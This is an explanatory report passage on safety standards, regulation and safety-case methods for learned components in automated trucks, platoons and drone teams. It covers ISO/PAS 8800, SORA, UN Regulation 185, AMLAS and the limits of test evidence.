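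Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable, then use long test drives and simulation to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. This includes searching for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off hazardous behavior. An annex gives guidance on machine learning and on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, but the V2X guidance concerns what a single vehicle does with the messages it receives.

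*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) contains most of the specific advice on learned components. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard because it needs less agreement. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its framework covers the whole life of a component. Developers derive safety requirements, check the quality and completeness of the data, choose an architecture that limits the effects of errors, verify the result and collect evidence for a safety argument. ISO has listed the document for revision since 10 February 2026, so parts of it may soon change.

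ISO/PAS 8800 also covers interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety. This seems to include a roadside unit whose learned detector reports a pedestrian, or another car that shares its detections. The maker of the receiving car remains responsible and would have to show that its car can handle a wrong report from a machine it neither built nor trained. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore addresses cooperation more than ISO 26262 does, but it still treats safety from the perspective of a single vehicle.

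Two more documents cover the automated driving system as a whole. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles that drive themselves in at least some conditions, including vehicles in which a person must take over on request. UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address, including machine learning, data links and maintenance, but does not prescribe tests. Its third edition, from 2023, added material on driverless trucks. Both documents can cover a truck that drives in a platoon, but neither gives a method for assessing the platoon.

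### Approval of automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first international regulations for driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system, and they must demonstrate that their driving system as a whole poses no unreasonable risk, whether or not it contains neural networks.

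WP.29 adopted two texts on driverless vehicles. One is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation for countries with other systems, such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The first text will become UN Regulation 185. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it in December 2026. The UN News headline *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) wrongly suggests that the matter is settled.

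The vehicles covered by the regulation include cars, buses and goods vehicles of every weight, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A driverless truck in a platoon would need approval like any other driverless truck. Each approval would apply to one type of vehicle, but a platoon might contain three types from three manufacturers.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' session notes, the representative of OICA, the carmakers' international association, welcomed the draft regulations as a basis for certification. The notes also mention a delegate who appreciated the work but said that more needed to be done, and whose country was writing more detailed rules of its own. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, similarly calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive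 validation of the technology. The UN's working party on automated vehicles has asked for three more years for its expert group to deal with the remaining items (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). That work would be the natural place to add rules for vehicles that cooperate.

The EU votes in WP.29 on behalf of its members, and the Council of the EU dealt with the EU's position before the June session. The EU's own Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as the European Commission adopted it in 2022, allows manufacturers to obtain approval for small series of fully automated vehicles, up to 1,500 cars of one type a year. It covers vehicles that travel a predefined route between two hubs, which is close to the use ENSEMBLE planned for its autonomous trucks.

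The law behind it, the General Safety Regulation of 2019, is one of the few binding texts that mention platoons. It lists a harmonised data format, for uses such as multi-brand platoons, among the matters that the Commission should regulate. A shared format would let the trucks exchange data, but it wouldn't require anyone to assess the platoon they form.

### Drones: SORA step by step

EU law puts a drone flight in the "specific" category if it is too risky for the "open" category, where small drones fly under simple limits, but not risky enough to need full aircraft certification. The recommended way to assess these flights is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published the current version as *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), and EASA adopted it in an edition dated September 2025.

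SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours. Operators use tables, rather than calculating these rates, to convert a description of the flight into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI, which sets the level of evidence required.

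In this example, ten drones search farmland for a missing walker. Each is 0.9 metres across, can fly at up to 20 metres a second and stays below 100 metres, mostly out of the pilot's sight.

1. **Describe the operation.** The operator draws the volume where the drones will normally fly and a surrounding margin for when they stray. A buffer on the ground goes around both. A common rule makes it as wide as the drones are high, here 100 metres.
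2. **Find the ground risk class.** It depends on the drone's size and top speed and on the most densely populated part of the area. For drones up to 1 metre and 25 metres a second, over fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the class is 3. If the buffer touched a village with 300 people per square kilometre, it would be 4.
3. **Reduce it, if possible.** The operator can claim one point if buildings shelter most people from a falling drone. Here that would give class 2, which leads to the same result in step 7, so the operator claims nothing.
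4. **Find the air risk class.** This runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d. The example assumes class b, for airspace where an encounter is unlikely but possible.
5. **Reduce it before the flight.** The operator could restrict the time or the area to avoid other aircraft. The example assumes no such reduction.
6. **Plan how to avoid aircraft in flight.** Class b calls for a low standard, and the operator might use a receiver that shows nearby aircraft and a rapid descent.
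7. **Read off the SAIL.** Ground class 3 and air class b give SAIL II.
8. **Keep the drones inside the area.** The operator looks at the surroundings as far as a drone could fly in three minutes, with a minimum of 5 kilometres. At 20 metres a second it would fly 3.6, so the minimum applies. With no dense city or huge crowd nearby, the lowest level of containment is enough.
9. **Meet the safety objectives.** There are 17, on matters such as maintenance, training and the radio link. At SAIL II the operator has to meet ten at low robustness and one, on operating procedures, at medium. For the other six, the operator has nothing to show the authority.
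10. **Compile the evidence** and apply for authorisation.

The objectives are numbered up to 24, but some numbers are skipped, so there are fewer than 24 objectives. *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*, an article in the trade magazine *Drones*, still gives the total as 24.

A measure's "robustness" depends on how much it reduces risk and how well that reduction has been demonstrated, and the weaker of the two sets the level. For low robustness, a declaration by the operator is normally enough. The six objectives not required at SAIL II include building the drone to an airworthiness standard and designing it with system safety in mind. A learned component that steers the drone around trees would fall under the system safety objective. The tables set the same requirements for learned software as for any other software. However, EASA refers operators at SAIL II to further guidance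 when a design has novel or complex features with little operational experience, and a neural network in the flight controls would probably qualify.

SORA counts only deaths among uninvolved people on the ground and in other aircraft, so it would not count the team's failure to find the missing walker.

A change in the airspace can matter far more than a change in the drones. If a rescue helicopter joins the search and the authority raises the air risk to class c, the SAIL rises from II to IV. All 17 objectives then apply, 13 at medium robustness and four at high. Up to SAIL III the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies, but at SAIL IV EASA has to verify the design. An operator can't obtain that verification in the middle of a search. In practice, the operator can agree with the helicopter crew on who flies where and when, which would count in step 5 of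 SORA if the operator had planned it beforehand.

### Ten drones get the same answer as one

The number of drones is not an input to any of these tables, because SORA's target is a rate per flight hour. One drone over the same farmland would also be rated SAIL II.

The SAIL would be higher if the whole team counted as one aircraft. Each point of ground risk corresponds to roughly ten times as many people at risk. Ten drones over the same fields expose each resident to about ten times the hourly chance of a crash, which would add a point. Ground risk class 4 with air risk class b gives SAIL III, where the operator must show compliance with 16 objectives instead of 11. A hundred drones would add two points and reach SAIL IV. This is only an illustration, and it would be too strict for a team that finishes the search in a tenth of the time.

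For drones that fly relative to each other, as in a light show, EASA recommends that operators examine common-mode (common-cause) failures and work with the authority to adapt SORA. It expects operators to have a plan for keeping their own drones apart, but leaves the risk of collision between two drones to a future revision. Applicants therefore have to propose their own method for the hardest part of the assessment, and the outcome may depend on which national authority reviews it.

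The UK has a clearer rule. Its version of SORA (UK CAA's *Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment (UK SORA)*) may not be used for several drones flying at once, and applicants have to contact the Civil Aviation Authority about alternatives. The UK CAA has also written guidance for swarms, which it defines as drones that somebody controls collectively rather than individually. This is one of the few official documents about the group as a whole. It covers only rotary-wing drones that stay within the pilot's sight, so it would not apply to the search team in the example.

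### Standards for learned software in aircraft

ASTM F3269 is the closest thing to a standard for the Simplex designs, in which a verified backup takes over from an unverified controller. ASTM, a US-based standards body, revised it in 2021. It describes how to use runtime assurance to keep an aircraft within safe bounds when it has a complex function, which may be a neural network. Developers have to show that the monitor, the backup and the switch work. The standard is written for one aircraft with one set of limits, so a rule such as "no more than three drones in this zone" does not fit easily, because no single drone's monitor can check it without information from the others.

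EASA is working on rules for machine-learned components. An EASA paper (2026) sorts AI into levels by its relation to the people who use it. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A single search drone can use AI at more than one level. Its detector, which marks possible finds for an operator to judge, would be Level 1, and software that chooses the drone's path under the operator's supervision would be Level 2.

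In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Applicants would have to show, among other things, that their data represent the conditions of use, that the model performs well on new inputs and that people can oversee it. In June 2026 EASA added a proposed third issue of its concept paper, a more detailed guidance document. Neither is in force. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. Drone makers will therefore have to wait for the second proposal to learn exactly what they must do.

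The industry's own standard has also been slow. In 2019, the US-based engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write one standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It describes how to develop aeronautical systems that contain machine learning, from requirements through data to verification. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists 31 December 2026, and the document is still a draft. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027. This suggests the first edition will suit a detector trained on labelled images better than a team of drones that learned to divide up an area by practising in simulation.

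### US rules for drones beyond the pilot's sight

Teams of search or delivery drones are of little use if each drone must stay within its pilot's sight. In the US, flights beyond visual line of sight still depend largely on case-by-case permission. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would let qualified operators make such flights routinely, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and put safety and cybersecurity measures in place, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

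The proposal addresses groups of drones more directly than SORA does. An operator with a simple permit could run up to 100 active delivery drones, while a larger fleet would need a certificate and closer FAA supervision. Approved data services would help operators plan routes that keep drones apart. The fleet cap is crude, because a hundred drones with the same bad software update can do a great deal of damage, but it does take into account that fleet size affects risk. The proposal has no special requirements for learned components.

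The final rule missed the April 2026 deadline set by an executive order. The FAA reopened comments in January on right of way and on how drones should detect other aircraft, and sent a draft for White House review in July. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the review was still under way, four days before the deadline set by law. Meanwhile, the FAA grants individual waivers, including one in November that let the company Skyways fly a drone from the Louisiana coast to an oil platform, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

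### General rules for AI

NIST, the US standards institute, published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework applies to any AI system and groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). It gives no failure rates or test methods for vehicles, so an engineer who already follows ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 will find little new in it. It may help more with a fleet's other AI, such as software that assigns requests to remote workers, which the vehicle standards barely cover.

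The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to vehicles and drones indirectly. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft. Makers of most other products covered by these laws must meet the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For vehicles and aircraft, the Act instead amends the sector's own laws so that the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules. Article 108 does this for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 for road vehicles. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Article 108.

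The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A drone maker cannot rely on these dates alone, because the requirements will apply to it only once the aviation rules contain them. EASA's September paper, written after the amendment, still describes Article 108 as the route for adding them. Carmakers are in the same position but have no published proposal comparable to EASA's to prepare for.

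The table compares the documents as they stood in December 2026.

| Document | Force | Edition or status | Learned components | Cooperating machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | 2018; third edition in preparation | No specific method | One vehicle |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | 2022 | Guidance in an annex | Messages as an input |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | 2024; listed for revision | Main subject | Outside AI as an influence |
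| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | 2025 | Part of the driving system | One vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 | Covered | One product and its data links |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding once adopted | Earliest adoption January 2027 | Part of the driving system | One vehicle type |
| EU 2022/1426 | Binding | In force | Part of the driving system | One vehicle type |
| SORA 2.5 | EU guidance | September 2025 edition | Only as a novel feature | Adapted case by case |
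| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | 2021 | Kept within limits by a monitor | One aircraft |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Comments under review | Main subject | No specific rules |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Main subject | One system |
| FAA Part 108 | Proposed law | White House review | No specific rules | Fleet caps, route planning |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Version 1.0, 2023 | All AI | No specific rules |
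| EU AI Act | Binding | Amended July 2026 | Through sector rules | No specific rules |

### Why the documents stop at one machine

The documents that cover learned components most thoroughly cover teams least, and the reverse is nearly true. This is a problem for a truck platoon whose followers rely on both neural networks and radio messages. An assessor could approve every truck under UN Regulation 185, with ISO/PAS 8800 as supporting evidence, without examining a fault that makes them all brake late together.

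There are good reasons for the narrow scope. A manufacturer can change its own truck but not a competitor's, and an authority needs somebody to hold to account. Also, if a vehicle is safe whatever it receives by radio, nobody needs to assess its partners. SAE's position on cooperation is similar. It is largely right for cars that only share detections, but not for trucks that drive 0.3 seconds apart.

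Among drone regulators, by contrast, the UK CAA wants more proof where the risk to third parties is greater, and EASA calls for evidence in proportion to the effect on safety. On this view, a team of small drones flying over empty fields doesn't justify a heavy process, and an authority can ask for more when it is concerned about a particular application. This keeps small operators in business, but authorities may never learn from each other's case-by-case decisions.

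Several people want rules that go further. Nilsson proposed treating a platoon as one system, with a level above ASIL D, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 did not include this. Missy Cummings has called for federal rules on backup remote operations, and Philip Koopman has demanded that robotaxi companies prove they can handle an earthquake. Both are fleet-level requirements, because neither problem shows up in a test of one car. Giacomossi and colleagues set a separate and much stricter limit for collisions within a drone team, since SORA leaves those collisions for later.

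Regulators are discussing flights with several drones per pilot. A report by NEDO (2025), a Japanese government research agency, follows these talks at EASA, the UK CAA, JARUS and ICAO, the UN's aviation organisation. JARUS also has a document on managing such flights. Most of this work concerns how many drones one pilot can handle. That limit matters, but even a pilot who handles ten drones perfectly can't help if all ten have the same faulty landing sensor.

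No comparable effort for platoons seems to be under way in the UN process. Probably the most useful first step, and a small one, would be to require manufacturers seeking approval to name the faults that could affect every truck in a platoon at once and to show what each truck would do. ENSEMBLE's engineers could have done this in their hazard analysis with the guide words they already used, but they assumed one independent malfunction at a time.

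### Do companies follow them?

Little evidence has been published, least of all for voluntary standards. A company can say it follows ISO/PAS 8800 without having to show anyone the result. ENSEMBLE, a publicly funded project, published the fullest application of ISO 26262 to a team of vehicles, which led the partners to return to longer gaps between vehicles. Manufacturers rarely publish comparable analyses of products they sell.

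In December 2021 Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under UN Regulation 157, an earlier and narrower rule for systems that keep a car in its lane in motorway traffic. The approval shows that a carmaker can satisfy a UN rule on automated driving, but a car driving under this rule keeps its lane without help from other vehicles.

The machine-learning system closest to approval in aviation may be one that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites an EASA manager who thought it could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. The consultancy EU Drone Port says it has experience with authorisations for drone light shows and for surveillance with several drones. It sells help with such applications, so its claim is evidence that authorities grant them, but not of how carefully they examine failures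 shared across a group.

In the US, the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports that seven drone operators hold the certificate the FAA requires of air carriers. Amazon already had one when two of its MK30 drones hit the same crane in Arizona. The FAA had therefore examined the company's organisation, training and procedures, presumably including its two daily scans for obstacles. The certificate didn't require Amazon to stop the second drone when the first one disappeared.

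## How is the evidence put together into a safety case, and how much is enough?

A safety case, which both UL 4600 and the new UN rules call for, has to explain why anyone should expect a drone to avoid hitting a crane. Amazon's certificate shows that the FAA examined the company, but it doesn't contain that explanation. A good safety case lets a reader find the exact step in the argument they disagree with.

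### A small case: the platoon keeps a safe gap in rain

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) define the parts of a safety case in a report for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is the factual basis for it, and the argument is the reasoning that links the two. A claim made without justification is an assumption. "The platoon is safe" is too vague to test, so engineers break it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

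This example uses the three-truck convoy from the hazard analysis, in which the two following trucks have no drivers. When it rains, they drop back to a gap of 1.4 seconds, or 31 metres at 80 km/h. The safety case's top claim is that, on approved motorways in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, a following truck hits a vehicle ahead less than once in 10 million hours. All the numbers are invented.

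| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 31 metres is enough | The braking formula leaves room to spare | Brake tests on wet roads | The truck ahead brakes at no more than 5 m/s²; the follower manages at least 4 and reacts within half a second |
| Followers drop back when it rains | A rain sensor sets the wider gap, and a dead sensor counts as rain | Sensor tests, deliberate faults | The sensor reacts before the road is slippery |
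| A follower notices a vehicle that cuts in | Radar and a learned camera detector both watch the gap, and either can trigger the brakes | Recorded cut-ins in rain | Radar and detector miss vehicles independently |
| No single fault stops both followers from braking | Each has its own sensors and can brake without the radio | Tests with the radio cut | The list of shared faults is complete |

The half-second delay uses up 11.1 metres and the difference in braking another 12.3, which leaves about 7.7 metres. If worn tyres reduced the follower's braking to 3 m/s², the difference in braking alone would use up 33 metres, so the first claim depends on somebody checking the tyres.

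The third claim depends on the learned component. Suppose a vehicle cuts in once an hour in rain, and the follower hits it if both the radar and the detector miss it. If the radar misses one vehicle in 10,000, the detector may miss at most one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the radar missed. By the 3/n rule, testing the detector on 3,000 such vehicles without a miss would support this limit. But to collect those 3,000 vehicles, engineers would have to record 30 million cut-ins over 30 million hours of driving in rain.

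If the radar and detector miss vehicles independently, any 3,000 cut-ins are enough to test the detector, and another 30,000 are enough for the radar. The independence assumption in the last column therefore removes the need for more than 99.8% of the test driving. But the assumption is doubtful, because a narrow motorcycle in heavy spray is hard for both sensors to detect.

### AMLAS: a case for one learned component

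AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building this lowest part of the case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Engineers finish each stage by filling in a template for part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) works through the stages for a camera-based stop-sign detector.

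| Stage | What engineers do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Give the component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames; report a false one in under 1%; place it to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measures that developers can train and test against | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, in set ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions |
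| 3. Data | Check that data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have; add artificial images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | Train several models, log each decision and choose one | Pick the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Test on difficult new data, independently of the developers | Find the fog level at which precision drops below 0.90 |
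| 6. Deployment | Test on the vehicle's hardware and monitor in use | Repeat the tests after compressing the model to fit the vehicle's computer |

For the platoon, stage 1 would produce the limit of one missed cut-in in 1,000, and stage 2 would have to turn it into something measurable on images. The stop-sign example shows why this translation is the hardest step. If testers count the 95% over all frames, a detector can pass even if it misses the same one sign in 20 in every frame, and the car drives past that sign. Mean average precision also combines missed, false and misplaced signs in one score. Paterson and colleagues recognise that engineers must still show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

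Completeness is also hard to achieve. The six conditions in the example, with three or four values each, make 1,728 combinations. Developers would need more than half a million signs to have 300 independent ones for each combination, which is enough to support a miss rate of one in 100. Labels are also less reliable than they look. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time.

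Engineers have used AMLAS on real components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed a hazard that the designers had not listed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. Paterson and colleagues report evidence that AMLAS is applicable, but no evidence yet that components built with it have fewer accidents.

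AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error, which would include drones that practised dividing up a search area in simulation.

### SACE: the whole vehicle

The requirements that AMLAS takes as input come from York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe its eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept. They then pass the requirements down through each level of the design and develop the design to meet them. The remaining stages cover hazardous failures, operation outside the defined context, and verification.

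For the convoy, the stage on operation outside the context would cover a follower that has lost its platoon, because a follower may drive only as part of a platoon. The engineers would have to show that stopping on the hard shoulder or in the lane is acceptably safe.

*Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but *known* operating domains, so the overturned trailer remains a problem. Hawkins, who helped write both methods, and Shahbeigi also concede that neither method gives detailed guidance on how to write clear safety requirements for a learned component or how to judge whether those requirements are good enough.

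### AERoS: the behaviour of a group

A swarm can cause harm that no single robot causes. In a cloakroom staffed by robots, each robot might pass all its tests, yet together they could block an exit. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the six stages of AMLAS to emergent behaviour, which is what a group does as a result of its members' interactions. Its example is a cloakroom swarm that collects, stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

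The scoping stage traces how a single robot's failure spreads through its neighbours and becomes a hazard for the whole group. The requirements stage then sets limits for the group as well as for each robot.

| Concern | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 m/s | Fewer than one in a day without faults, fewer than two in a day with faults |
| Lost communication | Less than 0.1% more of these collisions when a tenth of the robots can't communicate |
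| Blocked paths | Under 10% of the robots stationary outside the delivery area at any time |
| Guests | Speed below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest |
| Supervision | One trained person for 5 to 20 robots |

In the next stages, engineers specify what information each robot can access, such as the state of other robots within 5 metres, and design rules for individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour. They verify the result with whatever method suits each requirement. For example, they can use simulation or physical tests for a requirement about broken wheel motors, and a probabilistic model for one about how long robots stand still. Before real use, they test the swarm where they can shut down all the robots at once.

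The most useful idea for drones is to set a limit for the group under a stated level of faults. For example, a search team could be required to still cover every strip when one drone in ten stops communicating. The cloakroom's numbers need more work. If the robots had one fast collision every two days, a 0.1% increase would add one collision in 2,000 days, which no practical test could detect.

Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the requirements with one safety expert and a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square, far smaller than a venue for 10,000 guests. They simulated every requirement except one, that guests carry devices that show the robots where they are. They say a full worked example is still to come. Later work has begun to build on the method, including *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which takes its requirements from it. AERoS covers interaction but not learning, so a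 team of drones with learned detectors would also need AMLAS.

### Putting a number on assurance

The arguments so far are in words, so a machine can't act on them while it is moving. Asaadi, Denney and Pai tried to calculate the confidence that a claim holds, taking as their example an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and an ordinary controller steers.

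Their early paper *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) covers the network alone. They trained a statistical model on 600 flight-simulator samples to predict the network's error, with a margin of uncertainty. In familiar conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected from a bell curve. The uncertainty rose in fog and in the evening, conditions the model hadn't been trained on. It also rose for about 350 images from familiar conditions, probably because the 600 samples covered those conditions poorly.

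Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, moved from the network to the aircraft. They calculated

Pr(|distance from centreline| < 2 metres)

with a Bayesian network that is updated over time. It combines the current image, the neural network's recent estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a detector for unfamiliar images. An image that the detector flags counts for less, and predictions up to two seconds ahead become less certain. In one test, the probability was about 95%. If the chance of being more than 2 metres off reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds, and the system can slow or stop the aircraft.

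The table shows how often the camera system and the Bayesian model detected that the aircraft was more than 2 metres off, and how often they raised a false alarm.

| Test conditions | Camera system: noticed | False alarms | Bayesian model: noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |

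The last row is the best evidence for the method, because the camera system missed almost every deviation in overcast weather and the Bayesian model caught nearly all of them. But the model and the tests relied on the same simulator, so the agreement may be weaker on a real runway.

The 30% threshold may also fail to stop the aircraft when the model's inputs are unlike its training data. Asaadi and colleagues report that the model spreads its probability evenly for such inputs. It divides the runway into nine bands, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. If "evenly" means one ninth for each band, the model's estimated chance of being too far off is 2/9, or 22%. This is below the threshold, so the aircraft would keep taxiing with no information from the model about its position.

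### Why testing alone falls short

A probability of 95% at one moment also falls far short of a rate of one crash in 10 million hours. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a hundred platoons driving day and night. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

A system that only just meets the target is also unlikely to pass. Its chance of getting through 30 million hours without a failure is e⁻³, or 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to be about 28 times safer than the target requires.

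Teams need more test evidence because their vehicles can be combined in many ways. The 15 kinds of truck from the earlier example (five manufacturers with three software versions each) can form 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 different three-truck platoons, counting order. Sharing 30 million hours equally would give each about 8,900 hours, enough to support a rate of about one failure in 3,000 hours. Engineers can pool the results only if they can argue that the differences between trucks don't matter, but a fault in how two versions exchange messages is a difference that does matter.

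A software update then makes part of the evidence out of date. Test hours on the brakes still count in full, but those on the old detector count for much less. If the fleet has driven 100,000 hours since the update, those hours alone support a failure rate of only one per 33,000 hours. Engineers can recover some of the evidence without more driving by running the new detector on stored images, but those images can't show how the driver behind would have reacted if the truck had braked earlier. Paterson and colleagues therefore repeat the deployment stage of AMLAS after every update.

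### What a robotaxi fleet's crash record can show

Field data include conditions from real traffic that nobody thought to include in tests. A 2025 comparison by Waymo's own researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The reduction for injury crashes at junctions was 96%. Waymo has since updated its figures as the fleet has driven farther.

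This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average drivers would have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles and a roughly even chance of none. It would take about 250 million miles without a death to support the claim that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one, and death rates on city streets differ from the national average. The total also covers many software versions, so it is better evidence about the fleet's past safety than about the version on the road today.

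The comparison can't show much about cooperation, because each Waymo car keeps its distance using its own sensors and doesn't rely on radio messages from nearby cars to brake in time. There is also no human benchmark for a platoon, since no human driver can safely follow 0.3 seconds behind a truck. A haulier could compare platoons with ordinary trucks, but only once large numbers of platoons were on the road.

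### The uncertainty that remains

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, sort the remaining uncertainty into three kinds. In the rain example, specification uncertainty includes whether 10 millimetres an hour is the right limit and whether one crash in 10 million hours is acceptable. They point out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting such numerical criteria, so someone has to choose and justify them. Technical uncertainty includes how the detector responds to spray it has not encountered before. Assurance uncertainty concerns the safety case itself, including whether the independence assumption holds now and will still hold next winter.

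More testing reduces the second kind, but it can't determine what society should accept. Burton and McDermid also restrict their proposals to machine learning in specific, well-defined tasks. They leave out end-to-end models, for which a case like the one above would be hard to write because it includes a claim about a separate detector.

Burton returned to the question with Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (2025), a paper for a 2026 symposium. They analyse what causes uncertainty in these arguments and which additions to conventional methods could reduce it. They conclude that combining the additions in one framework might go some way towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

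### Confirmation bias, paperwork and the replies

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the main criticisms of assurance cases from earlier research. Engineers get little guidance on building a good argument, the cases handle uncertainty poorly, and their value depends on the regulator's culture. They are also prone to confirmation bias, because the person writing a case sets out to show that the system is safe and looks for supporting evidence.

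In the best-known example, a British military patrol plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed that decades of flying had shown the Nimrod to be safe, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise.

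The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case automatically as engineers add their documents. This saves work, but it can also create false confidence, because a finished diagram can look just as convincing when the evidence in it is poor.

One reply is to write the objections into the case. Bloomfield and colleagues call them defeaters and distinguish two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed a motorcycle in spray. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the use of artificial rain in the test images. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater or reduce their confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest a counter-case, in which somebody tries to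 refute the claim. This is probably the best protection against bias, because it makes finding fault someone's job.

Independent review is the usual safeguard, and AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development. But review works only if the reviewers do the checking. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case had failed to check it properly.

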